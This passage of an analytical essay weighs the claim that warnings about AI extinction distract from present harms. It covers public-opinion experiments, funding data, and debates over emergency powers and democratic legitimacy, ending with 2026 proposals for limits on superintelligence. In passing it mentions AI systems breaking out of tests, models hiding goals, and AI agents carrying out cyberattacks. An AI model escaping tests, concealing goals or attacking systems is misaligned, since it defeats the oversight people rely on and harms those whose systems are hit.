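Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the distraction argument as a series of premises. On their reconstruction, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases excitement about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves.
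- It helps companies steer public discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to write laws for AI systems that do not exist yet.

These effects are said to distract people from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But the release of ChatGPT may be a simpler explanation, because it could have increased both investment and fear. Executives were also prominent in policy debates in other industries, and those in tobacco and energy usually played down risks. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

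Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they allow for some trade-offs. For example, people worried about bias may want developers to spend their time cleaning training data, while people worried about a takeover may consider that work useless.

They make a good case that critics have asserted the causal links without showing them, but their own evidence that the links are absent is thinner. Newsom's decisions are those of one governor in one year, and a legislature that passed laws on deepfakes might have passed more if nobody had mentioned extinction. One co-author, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI.

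### Three experiments on public concern

Public concern is the part of the distraction argument that researchers can test most directly. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

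Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group on existential risks from AI, one on its immediate harms and one on its benefits. The fourth read nothing. For consistency, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. The immediate harms included bias, misinformation and job losses. If the distraction argument is right about individuals, people who read about extinction should have become less worried about these harms.

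The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings. The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because testing many hypotheses at once makes some false positives likely.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
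| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

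The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, which rose slightly or hardly changed in most comparisons. In the June experiment, participants overall thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and that the two would matter about equally if they happened.

The exception is the result from May, when people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The distraction argument predicts this drop, and the p-value was just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The larger experiment in June did not reproduce the result. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the June effect between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a small distraction effect remains possible, but one as large as May's is unlikely.

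These results are good evidence against the idea that worrying about extinction makes people worry less about other AI harms. They tell us less about the effect of years of headlines, because participants read five and answered immediately. Participants could also rate every harm as highly as they liked, whereas a legislature with limited time has to choose which harms to address. The experiments measured public concern, and budgets or legislators' time could shift even if public concern did not.

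*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, makes a similar point. The result counts against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but does not show what happens to funding, expertise, regulators' attention and the political agenda. The review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can overlook documented harms.

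The experiments asked about harms from AI, which leaves a further gap when comparing AI catastrophe with democracy and wealth distribution in general. A person could stay concerned about biased algorithms but lose interest in voting rights or inheritance tax, which have little to do with AI.

### Funding, research and campaigning

Swoboda and colleagues also draw on a 2023 analysis that checked policy, Google searches, social media and funding for signs of distraction around the time interest in existential risk surged that spring. Searches for most present-day harms, and for the people and organisations working on them, held steady or grew. In a statistical model, interest in existential risk was associated with somewhat less interest in copyright and somewhat more in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish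 from zero.

The grants showed a similar pattern. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies present harms, $1 million over three years. In August 2023, after the extinction statement, it gave the institute $1.1 million over two years. The analysis acknowledged that this was weak evidence, because grant decisions can take months, a change in public mood may take even longer to affect what foundations fund, and other events could have affected the searches.

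Later figures show the same pattern. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI* reports that ten foundations have agreed to spend $500 million over five years in areas that include democracy, work and education. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 for the same institute. The European AI & Society Fund's *Call for proposals* offered €2 million in 2026 for work on public debate about data centres, jobs and young people's lives.

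Work on present harms has not run out of money, but its funding can grow and still be smaller than it would have been without concern about extinction risk. If philanthropists had never heard of that risk, they might have given $800 million to people-centred AI, or they might have taken little interest in AI and given $100 million. The funding totals alone can't show which would have happened.

Largely separate communities research the two kinds of danger. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to sort 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 into safety, which includes existential risk, and ethics, which concentrates on present harms. They found 2,874 papers purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 that mixed the two. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1%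 of collaborations stayed within one community, and 5% of papers provided more than 85% of the connections between the two communities.

Two fields can work separately without one taking attention from the other, as cardiology and dentistry do. The separation between safety and ethics research therefore does not by itself support the distraction argument, though some people think it does. The two fields had nearly equal numbers of papers at these conferences, which gives no sign that safety had pushed ethics out, but the counts can't show what each field would have produced without the other.

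Warning of extinction is also a poor way to get the public's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 campaign messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants picked the most and least compelling of four messages. They had to choose between messages this way, whereas a rating scale would have let them call every message important.

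Among the themes, jobs came first, children also did very well, and existential risk came last. Most groups ranked existential risk last or second-last, although people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through years of warnings about extinction, then rose in August 2025 after news stories about a teenager's suicide and his conversations with an AI chatbot.

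If extinction attracts so little interest, it can hardly have taken much public attention from other issues, at least before the events of 2026. Messages about inequality also did badly in the test, except among people aged 25 to 34. People seem to respond more readily to a threat to their own job than to an unfair distribution of wealth, even though AI might cause both.

The test has limits. The wording of a single message lowered the average for mental health, and three messages are a small sample of what could be said about extinction. Choosing a compelling message also takes less effort than writing to a legislator. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend talking about jobs and children to build public support for reducing AI risk, including the risk of extinction. Under that strategy, attention to present harms would help efforts to prevent catastrophe instead of competing with them.

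Arvind Narayanan, who helped write the 2023 reply to the extinction statement, has since said he was wrong about the distraction argument. He thinks the evidence doesn't support it for individual opinions or for the coalitions that influence policy, where campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work.

### Where trade-offs are shown and where people assume them

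Some trade-offs are clear without an experiment. A researcher who spends a year testing models for hidden goals can't spend the same year on election law. Grant-makers with fixed budgets also reject some work. Longview Philanthropy asked for proposals focused on AI-enabled power concentration "rather than adjacent issues like AI safety or existing inequalities", so a group fighting today's inequality could not expect money from that fund, however good its work.

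Official agendas can show a trade-off too. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk were related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues consider this reasonable because international meetings suit global dangers, just as climate summits concentrate on warming instead of local air pollution. That may justify the choice, but the organisers still gave most of the risk discussions to one kind of danger.

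The evidence is much weaker for the larger claim that talk of AI catastrophe makes societies neglect democracy and fair distribution. That claim holds only if the total amount of concern, money or legislative time is fixed, and the experiments suggest that concern, at least, is not. Moving money from one aim to the other would not always hurt the first, because audits of AI systems and protection for whistleblowers serve both.

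A serious trade-off is most plausible in legislative time. Researchers could look for one by checking whether, after the warnings of September 2026, committees dropped planned hearings on data centres or AI in schools to discuss superintelligence, or kept them and added new ones. They could also ask foundations which applications they rejected to make room for AI safety. Without such evidence, critics have good reason to question how a foundation divides a fixed budget, but much weaker reason to ask people to stop talking about catastrophe.

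## Deciding who may set the ranking and what it permits

Someone could accept that AI catastrophe matters more than democratic decline and still deny that this entitles anyone to override democratic procedure. A structural engineer may be right that a block of flats is about to fall down, but only a council or a court acting under a law can evict the tenants.

Most ways of putting catastrophe first raise no such problem. Researchers can change careers, foundations can move their grants and parliaments can pass licensing laws without affecting anyone's right to vote. Conflict arises when voters, legislators or judges refuse something the ranking seems to require. Shulman and Thornley thought governments should respect the voters in such cases. The fullest argument for sometimes overruling them comes from the debate over climate change.

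### Mittiga's argument that safety comes first

*Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (Mittiga, 2021) asks when authoritarian power could be legitimate. Mittiga calls a government authoritarian if it restricts rights, bypasses democratic processes and concentrates power in the executive.

He divides legitimacy into two levels. Foundational legitimacy depends on whether a government can keep its people safe, which includes securing food, water and shelter, preventing avoidable catastrophes and fighting off invaders. The government must also be able to keep doing this, so one that undermines its own future security may lack foundational legitimacy even in peacetime.

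Contingent legitimacy depends on whether a government uses its power in ways its subjects can accept. In rich democracies today, most people think this requires elections and individual rights. Other societies have looked for rulers with the right religion or ancestors. The English writer Robert Filmer thought legitimate rulers had to trace their descent from Adam.

Mittiga takes the ranking of the two levels from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who called securing order, safety and trust the "first" question of politics because a society must solve it before it can solve any others. Williams didn't think that solving it was always enough, and he held that a government must not become the kind of terror it exists to end.

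In ordinary times a government can satisfy both levels at once. In an emergency they may conflict. During the American Civil War, Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, which lets prisoners challenge their detention in court. During the Covid-19 pandemic, democracies delayed elections and banned meetings. Mittiga's argument for accepting such measures has four steps:

1. People cannot live well under fair institutions unless they are alive and reasonably safe.
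2. Keeping people safe therefore comes before any particular standard of acceptable government.
3. In a severe emergency, elections, rights or constitutional checks may stop a government from keeping people safe.
4. When they do, the government may relax or suspend them, and its legitimacy may even depend on doing so.

He sets three main conditions for emergency measures. They must be necessary, meaning no other workable option exists at the speed and scale required. They must have a reasonable chance of ending the crisis. And they must be proportionate, going only as far as the crisis requires and only in the areas of life it affects. He also favours a public test for when an emergency begins and ends, and regular review of the kind the Roman Senate gave to dictators' powers.

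These conditions rule out some cases, such as the Chilean government's use of martial law and curfews in 2019 in response to protests over a metro fare increase. Mittiga considers this illegitimate because the government was itself the main source of danger and could have calmed the protests by other means.

For climate change, he imagines a government that restricts meat-eating, censors climate denial, bars candidates with ties to polluting industries and overturns referendums against carbon taxes. He calls the argument "a warning" and says it is not an endorsement of authoritarianism. People who want to avoid legitimate authoritarian rule should prevent the emergencies that only such rule could resolve.

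Poscharsky (2024), in *Democratic Legitimacy despite climate Emergency*, thinks this disclaimer avoids responsibility, since Mittiga's theory still makes the capacity for authoritarian rule an essential part of legitimacy. The disclaimer shows what Mittiga hopes for, but his warning has force only if authoritarian rule would be justified in such an emergency. His argument therefore needs the same testing whatever he hopes for.

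The argument's second step is its weakest. Like the argument that people must survive to have rights, it shows that some safety is indispensable, but not that every gain in safety outweighs every loss of freedom. Mittiga's conditions fix much of this problem because they would forbid a government to suspend an election for a trivial gain in safety.

### Applying the conditions to AI

The argument first requires a credible threat. For climate change, Mittiga can cite the United Nations' scientific panel and harms that researchers have already measured. No comparable agreement exists about AI. Specialists in AI risk and skilled forecasters give very different estimates of the chance of a catastrophe, partly because they define catastrophe differently.

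Since the attack on Hugging Face, a large cyberattack by AI agents has been one of the better-established dangers. It might justify disconnecting part of a network for a week without a vote in parliament, but not postponing an election, which would do nothing to stop such an attack.

Emergency measures must also have a reasonable chance of working, and even a leader with unlimited powers could not create a missing safety method by decree. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, said in November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations". *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter in which the institute's directors told the prime minister that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently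 does what its developers intend.

A leader with emergency powers could order companies to stop developing AI, but only at home, so suspending democracy would contribute little to a worldwide halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) outlines one such halt. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit dangerous research. Because the members would not trust one another, they would track AI chips and check how the chips were used. People could keep using today's safe AI systems. An elected government could negotiate such an agreement and ask its legislature to approve it.

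The condition of necessity is harder still to meet. In Mittiga's examples, the public is often the obstacle. Voters in Washington State rejected a carbon tax, and French protesters fought higher fuel taxes. There is less reason to think voters are the obstacle with AI. Opposition to data centres was growing across party lines in the United States before the warnings of September 2026, while companies had strong commercial reasons to keep going. A government that stopped listening to voters might lose one of the main sources of pressure for caution while still listening to the companies.

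Critics of Mittiga make a similar argument about climate policy. *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025) argues that fossil-fuel interests can capture policy in democracies and autocracies alike, so the type of government is not the main constraint. The political theorist Nomi Claire Lazar argues that Mittiga's claims fail every step of a test of necessity, and that apocalyptic language can distract readers from these failures.

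Proportionality depends on the measure. A cap on the largest training runs would directly affect a few companies and leave nearly everyone's rights alone. Barnett's plan goes further and could involve tracking AI researchers and interviewing them about their work, which someone could reject while still supporting the cap.

Another question is when the emergency would end. Lazar and Jeremy Wallace rejected authoritarian responses to climate change in their essay *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation*. Mittiga (2025) replied in *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*. By his account, they argue that emergency powers suit sudden and temporary dangers, and that climate change is neither, so there is time to make laws. Mittiga asks them to imagine an asteroid that will probably hit Earth by the end of the century unless countries act at once and keep acting for decades. He would call that an emergency,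 although it is neither sudden nor brief.

The asteroid shows that a danger need not be sudden to be an emergency. But requiring an emergency to be temporary gives emergency powers an end date. A government can say when a flood is over. Once people know how to build dangerous AI, the danger may never end, and a government could renew its powers for as long as anyone might build it again. If it also had AI-run police and soldiers, it might no longer need public support to stay in office. It would then pose the kind of threat that makes a government illegitimate under Mittiga's own rule.

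### Who judges how much risk is acceptable

Even a government that met all these conditions would first have to decide that the danger was intolerable. In *Climate Change as Political Catastrophe*, a review of Mittiga's later book, Brinkmann (2025) doubts that the government can make this decision alone.

Brinkmann agrees with much of the argument in the extreme case. Mittiga's book concerns scarcity so severe that people can meet their basic needs only by preventing others from meeting theirs. Brinkmann finds it plausible that ordinary morality no longer applies in those conditions, but he thinks the argument depends mostly on how severe they are. A patient who will soon die without a change of lifestyle has little to deliberate about, whereas a patient who faces a lower quality of life can reasonably decide that some risks are worth taking.

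Most outcomes that people call AI catastrophes leave similar room for judgement. If AI threatened to put a third of workers out of a job, a country would have to weigh the harm against the downsides of each remedy. The fact that societies need functioning economies would not be enough to settle the matter.

Brinkmann also objects to the line between the two kinds of legitimacy. Every society has some crime, unrest and danger, and its citizens should decide how much is acceptable. That seems to make this a question of contingent legitimacy, which Mittiga wanted to rank second. If citizens must first decide how safe they want to be, a government can't use safety as a reason to overrule them.

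Suppose everyone agreed that training a new model carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all of humanity and a good chance of curing several cancers. Even then, a patient with one of those cancers and the parent of a healthy baby might reasonably disagree about whether to go ahead. A ruler who declared the risk intolerable and suspended parliament to prevent it would be settling that disagreement by force.

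The objection has a limit, because the people who accept a risk are often not the only ones who bear it. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction means 8 million expected deaths, only about 330,000 of them American. American voters can't consent on behalf of everyone else. This is a good reason to involve other countries in the decision, but it is a poor reason to give the American president more power over Americans.

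Brinkmann also points out that Mittiga's formula has an odd result for weak countries. Bangladesh's government would be illegitimate if it couldn't protect its people from climate change, which it may be unable to do, even though the country did little to cause the problem. Most countries are in the same position with AI. They have no leading AI company to regulate, and suspending their own constitutions would not protect them from one abroad.

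Poscharsky accepts for the sake of argument that whatever makes other political goods possible should come first. He then argues that information is more basic than safety, because rulers can't keep people safe unless they know what the danger is and what would reduce it. To get that information, a government may need to include people in its decisions. Farmers, for example, know which crops will survive on their land. He quotes the American philosopher John Dewey's remark that the person who wears the shoe knows best "where it pinches".

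This doesn't rule out authoritarian government in every case. As Poscharsky concedes, a defender could reply that rulers sometimes already have the information. He thinks they don't for climate change, because they can learn from natural science that they should cut emissions, but not how to change a whole society.

How much democracy helps a government manage the risks of AI depends largely on which information the government lacks. Ordinary citizens can report that an automated system has cut off their benefits or that their children are confiding in a chatbot, but they can't tell whether a model has a hidden goal. The people most likely to know that work at a few companies, and even an undemocratic government could ask them. But employees speak more freely when courts protect them and journalists can publish what they reveal. A government that censored alarming news to keep order would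 also block warnings about AI that it needed.

Poscharsky also discusses the political theorist Austrup's objection that rulers who ignore public opinion may face disobedience or revolt, which would replace one danger to public safety with another. The objection would apply to a halt to AI development if engineers thought the government had no right to impose it and kept working in secret.

### Cremer and Kemp on who defines the danger

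The same question arises earlier, when researchers decide what counts as a catastrophe. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) object that a small, unrepresentative group has defined existential risk and ranked its causes. They were themselves researchers in the field, at centres in Oxford and Cambridge.

They mainly criticize what they call the techno-utopian approach. It combines utilitarianism and a strong form of longtermism with transhumanism, the view that technology is valuable if it would make people longer-lived and more capable.

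These beliefs affect what the field calls a catastrophe. Under Bostrom's early definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it never reached technological maturity, roughly the highest feasible control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out that this definition puts nuclear extinction in the same category as a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major new technology, though many people would consider that future a success.

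Cremer and Kemp also give evidence that few people share the approach. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. A 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association found that 90% were men. The field's main centres were in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires supplied much of the money. Yet its ideas had reached the United Nations and the British government. Cremer and Kemp ask whom Toby Ord means by "we" when he writes that "we" could steer humanity to safety.

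Cremer and Kemp worry about the policies that might follow from the ranking. In a 2019 paper, Bostrom considered a world in which anyone could easily build a weapon able to destroy civilisation. One response he described was to have everyone wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, so that officials could send police or drones to stop an attack. Cremer and Kemp point out that Bostrom published this in a policy journal, with a list of policy implications, though some readers may take it as a thought experiment.

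One answer is that the case for preventing AI catastrophe doesn't depend on these beliefs. Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would probably agree on avoiding extinction. People who have never heard of transhumanism can also object to losing their courts, wages and public order. Shulman and Thornley's calculation counted only Americans alive today. The objection is therefore stronger against broad definitions of catastrophe that include lost technological potential than against a narrow one that covers mass death.

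An unrepresentative group can still be right, as Cremer and Kemp acknowledge. The first doctors to link smoking with lung cancer were few, but the truth of their findings didn't depend on how many people agreed with them.

But these replies support only the claim that extinction is bad and possible. A ranking also requires deciding how much freedom or equality is worth giving up to make extinction less likely. The objection holds on this point, because knowing how to train a neural network gives nobody special authority to decide that.

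In 2021 they also complained that the field so rarely considered stopping dangerous technology, and suspected that its members wanted the technology too much. That complaint is now dated, because by late 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were discussing limits in public.

Cremer and Kemp want a more varied group of researchers to write proposals for reducing risk, and the public to judge them through citizens' assemblies and surveys. They argue that diverse groups often make better judgements than like-minded experts, and that voters would reject extreme plans, such as sacrificing a billion living people for a tiny increase in the chance of a distant utopia. They acknowledge that many observers find the public too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. If the public were also too cautious about AI, people would wait longer for its benefits, but the public would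 be erring on the side of preventing catastrophe.

Mittiga now recommends something similar. In his 2025 reply, he calls for citizens' assemblies with legal authority over climate policy, ideally with members chosen by lot. He expects some people to find the assemblies' decisions "authoritarian", especially where they restrict property. Such an assembly could prioritize preventing AI catastrophe and impose severe limits on companies without taking power away from the public.

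### How emergency claims direct attention

Before anyone can use emergency powers, somebody has to persuade others that there is an emergency. Rubenstein (2015), in *Emergency Claims and Democratic Action*, proposes that scholars study this persuasion. In her account, particular people make an emergency claim when they tell particular audiences that a situation is an emergency. Those audiences may accept, reject or ignore the claim. Emergency politics consists of many such claims competing with one another.

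Jacob Coxon's posts about his resignation fit this description. They might have reached fewer people a year earlier, before the attack on Hugging Face, or if he had never worked at Anthropic.

Rubenstein finds three troubling features in emergency politics. The first is that emergency claims serve both the weak and the strong. She cites appeals from 2014 to treat gun violence in Chicago as an emergency. Such an appeal can bring help to a neglected neighbourhood, but one commentator wanted to send the National Guard. Similarly, an engineer can claim an emergency to expose a reckless company, and a president can do so to take the company over.

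Emergency claims also tend to disadvantage people whose situation has been bad for a long time. Rubenstein argues that a claim needs a historical benchmark to succeed, so that the audience can see that things are worse than usual. Chronic poverty fails this requirement because it was just as bad last year. It is therefore easier to present AI systems breaking out of a test as an emergency than a family's third generation of poverty, even if the poverty causes more suffering.

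Her remaining concern is that emergency politics often strengthens existing hierarchies. The heads of AI companies can get a meeting with a president in an afternoon, but a warehouse worker who expects to lose a job to a robot cannot.

Rubenstein's account gives people who hear that AI is an emergency a reason to ask who has said so and which other problems lack a spokesperson. It does not show that any particular emergency claim is false, and she leaves open what might replace emergency politics.

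### What states of emergency do to democracies

About 90% of the world's constitutions contain explicit rules for states of emergency, according to *State of Emergency* (2024). Researchers can therefore study what happens when leaders use those rules.

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This increase is relative, so a democracy with a 4% chance of eroding in an ordinary year (an invented number) would have a 7% chance under a state of emergency.

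Lührmann and Rooney explained the method of an earlier version in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). They used ratings from V-Dem, a project that draws on more than 3,000 experts on individual countries, to identify 54 cases in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. They then matched these cases with records of declared emergencies and allowed for other influences, including economic development and inequality. That version put the increase at 59%, which suggests that the exact size depends on choices in the analysis.

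They think emergencies let would-be autocrats gain power while appearing to follow the constitution. After a failed coup in 2016, Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, declared a state of emergency and began to rule by decree. His government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups.

Turkey also shows why it is hard to tell whether emergencies cause democratic decline. The coup attempt might have led to a crackdown even under ordinary law, and a president who already wanted more power had a good reason to declare an emergency. A leader's intentions are harder to control for statistically than a country's income. The title of the earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), compares emergencies to a fever, which may be a symptom of a sick democracy and also make it worse.

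*Terrorism and Democratic Recession* examines three ways terrorism might harm democracy: emergency powers, a larger apparatus of repression, and a populist style of politics. It tentatively concludes that the last two matter most. Formal emergency powers may not be the main danger with AI either. A country that never declared an AI emergency could still build a permanent system for monitoring programmers, and that system could outlast the fear that led to it.

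Cremer and Kemp treat nuclear weapons as the best precedent so far for how governments respond to an existential threat. Fear of a sudden attack led the United States to give the president alone the power to launch its missiles. Richard Nixon once boasted that he could pick up a telephone and have 70 million people dead within 25 minutes. The arrangement made the country less democratic, and Cremer and Kemp doubt that it made anyone safer.

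Some evidence also bears on whether breaking democratic rules helps in a crisis. *Worth the Sacrifice?* (Maerz, Lührmann and colleagues, 2020) found no relationship between governments' violations of democratic standards during the Covid-19 pandemic and their countries' death rates. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters that found more people died where executives had more emergency powers, even after accounting for the disaster's severity.

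These results are weak evidence of what would have happened otherwise. Governments facing worse outbreaks may have taken harsher measures, which could hide a benefit. A democracy can also impose a strict quarantine lawfully, so the pandemic finding is evidence against breaking democratic rules, but we can learn little from it about quarantines. Still, anyone who wants to suspend those rules for safety has to show that doing so would work, and this evidence doesn't support that claim.

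The damage emergency rule could do should be counted from the start. As a hypothetical example, suppose it would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 5% to 4% but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 1% to 3%. If the dictatorship would be half as bad as the catastrophe, the gain and the loss cancel out. Even a person who thinks catastrophe is twice as bad as anything else at stake would then have no reason to support emergency rule.

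### Who is setting priorities now

In practice, company executives and heads of government are proposing the ranking. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case they were needed (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

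Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why AI companies might want the government's help. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals and may not make the world much safer.

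On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that the companies themselves agree on limits. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, argues for restricting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

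In *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Faisal (2026) adds that the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Taken literally, this gives human control absolute priority over superintelligence, but it doesn't rank control against democracy or a fair distribution of wealth. Their post mentions individual freedom alongside human control without considering that the two might conflict.

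A company needs nobody's permission to go more slowly, so there is little democratic objection to the limits themselves. The difficulty comes when companies decide that they have met the safety standard and may take the next step, because they then accept a risk on behalf of everyone else, and the public can't vote them out if they misjudge it. OpenAI says in *AI policy window* that it will pursue voluntary standards "with or without government support", so these could take effect without any elected body's approval.

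The companies also have a stake in the rules, and even a firm that sincerely wants limits can prefer the ones that burden it least. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported in April that Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode AI, welcomed some of OpenAI's policy ideas, including audits and incident reports. But he also pointed out that OpenAI executives are involved in Leading the Future, a political action committee that lobbies for policies the industry likes.

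Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a different proposal on the same day while speaking to parliament's Liaison Committee, which questions prime ministers. He called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The Straits Times reported that he also told the committee there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack the week before on the ministry that pays Britain's pensions and benefits.

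Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency. The compact would call for incident reporting, independent safety checks and the ability for people to intervene in AI systems, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

Burnham has a better claim than Altman to speak for the public, because British voters can remove his government. But those voters are less than 1% of the world's population, and the G20 leaves out most countries and includes several without free elections. A compact among its members could keep AI under human control in a country ruled by very few people. Whether it also protected democracy would depend on details such as who appoints the independent inspectors and whether they may publish what they find.
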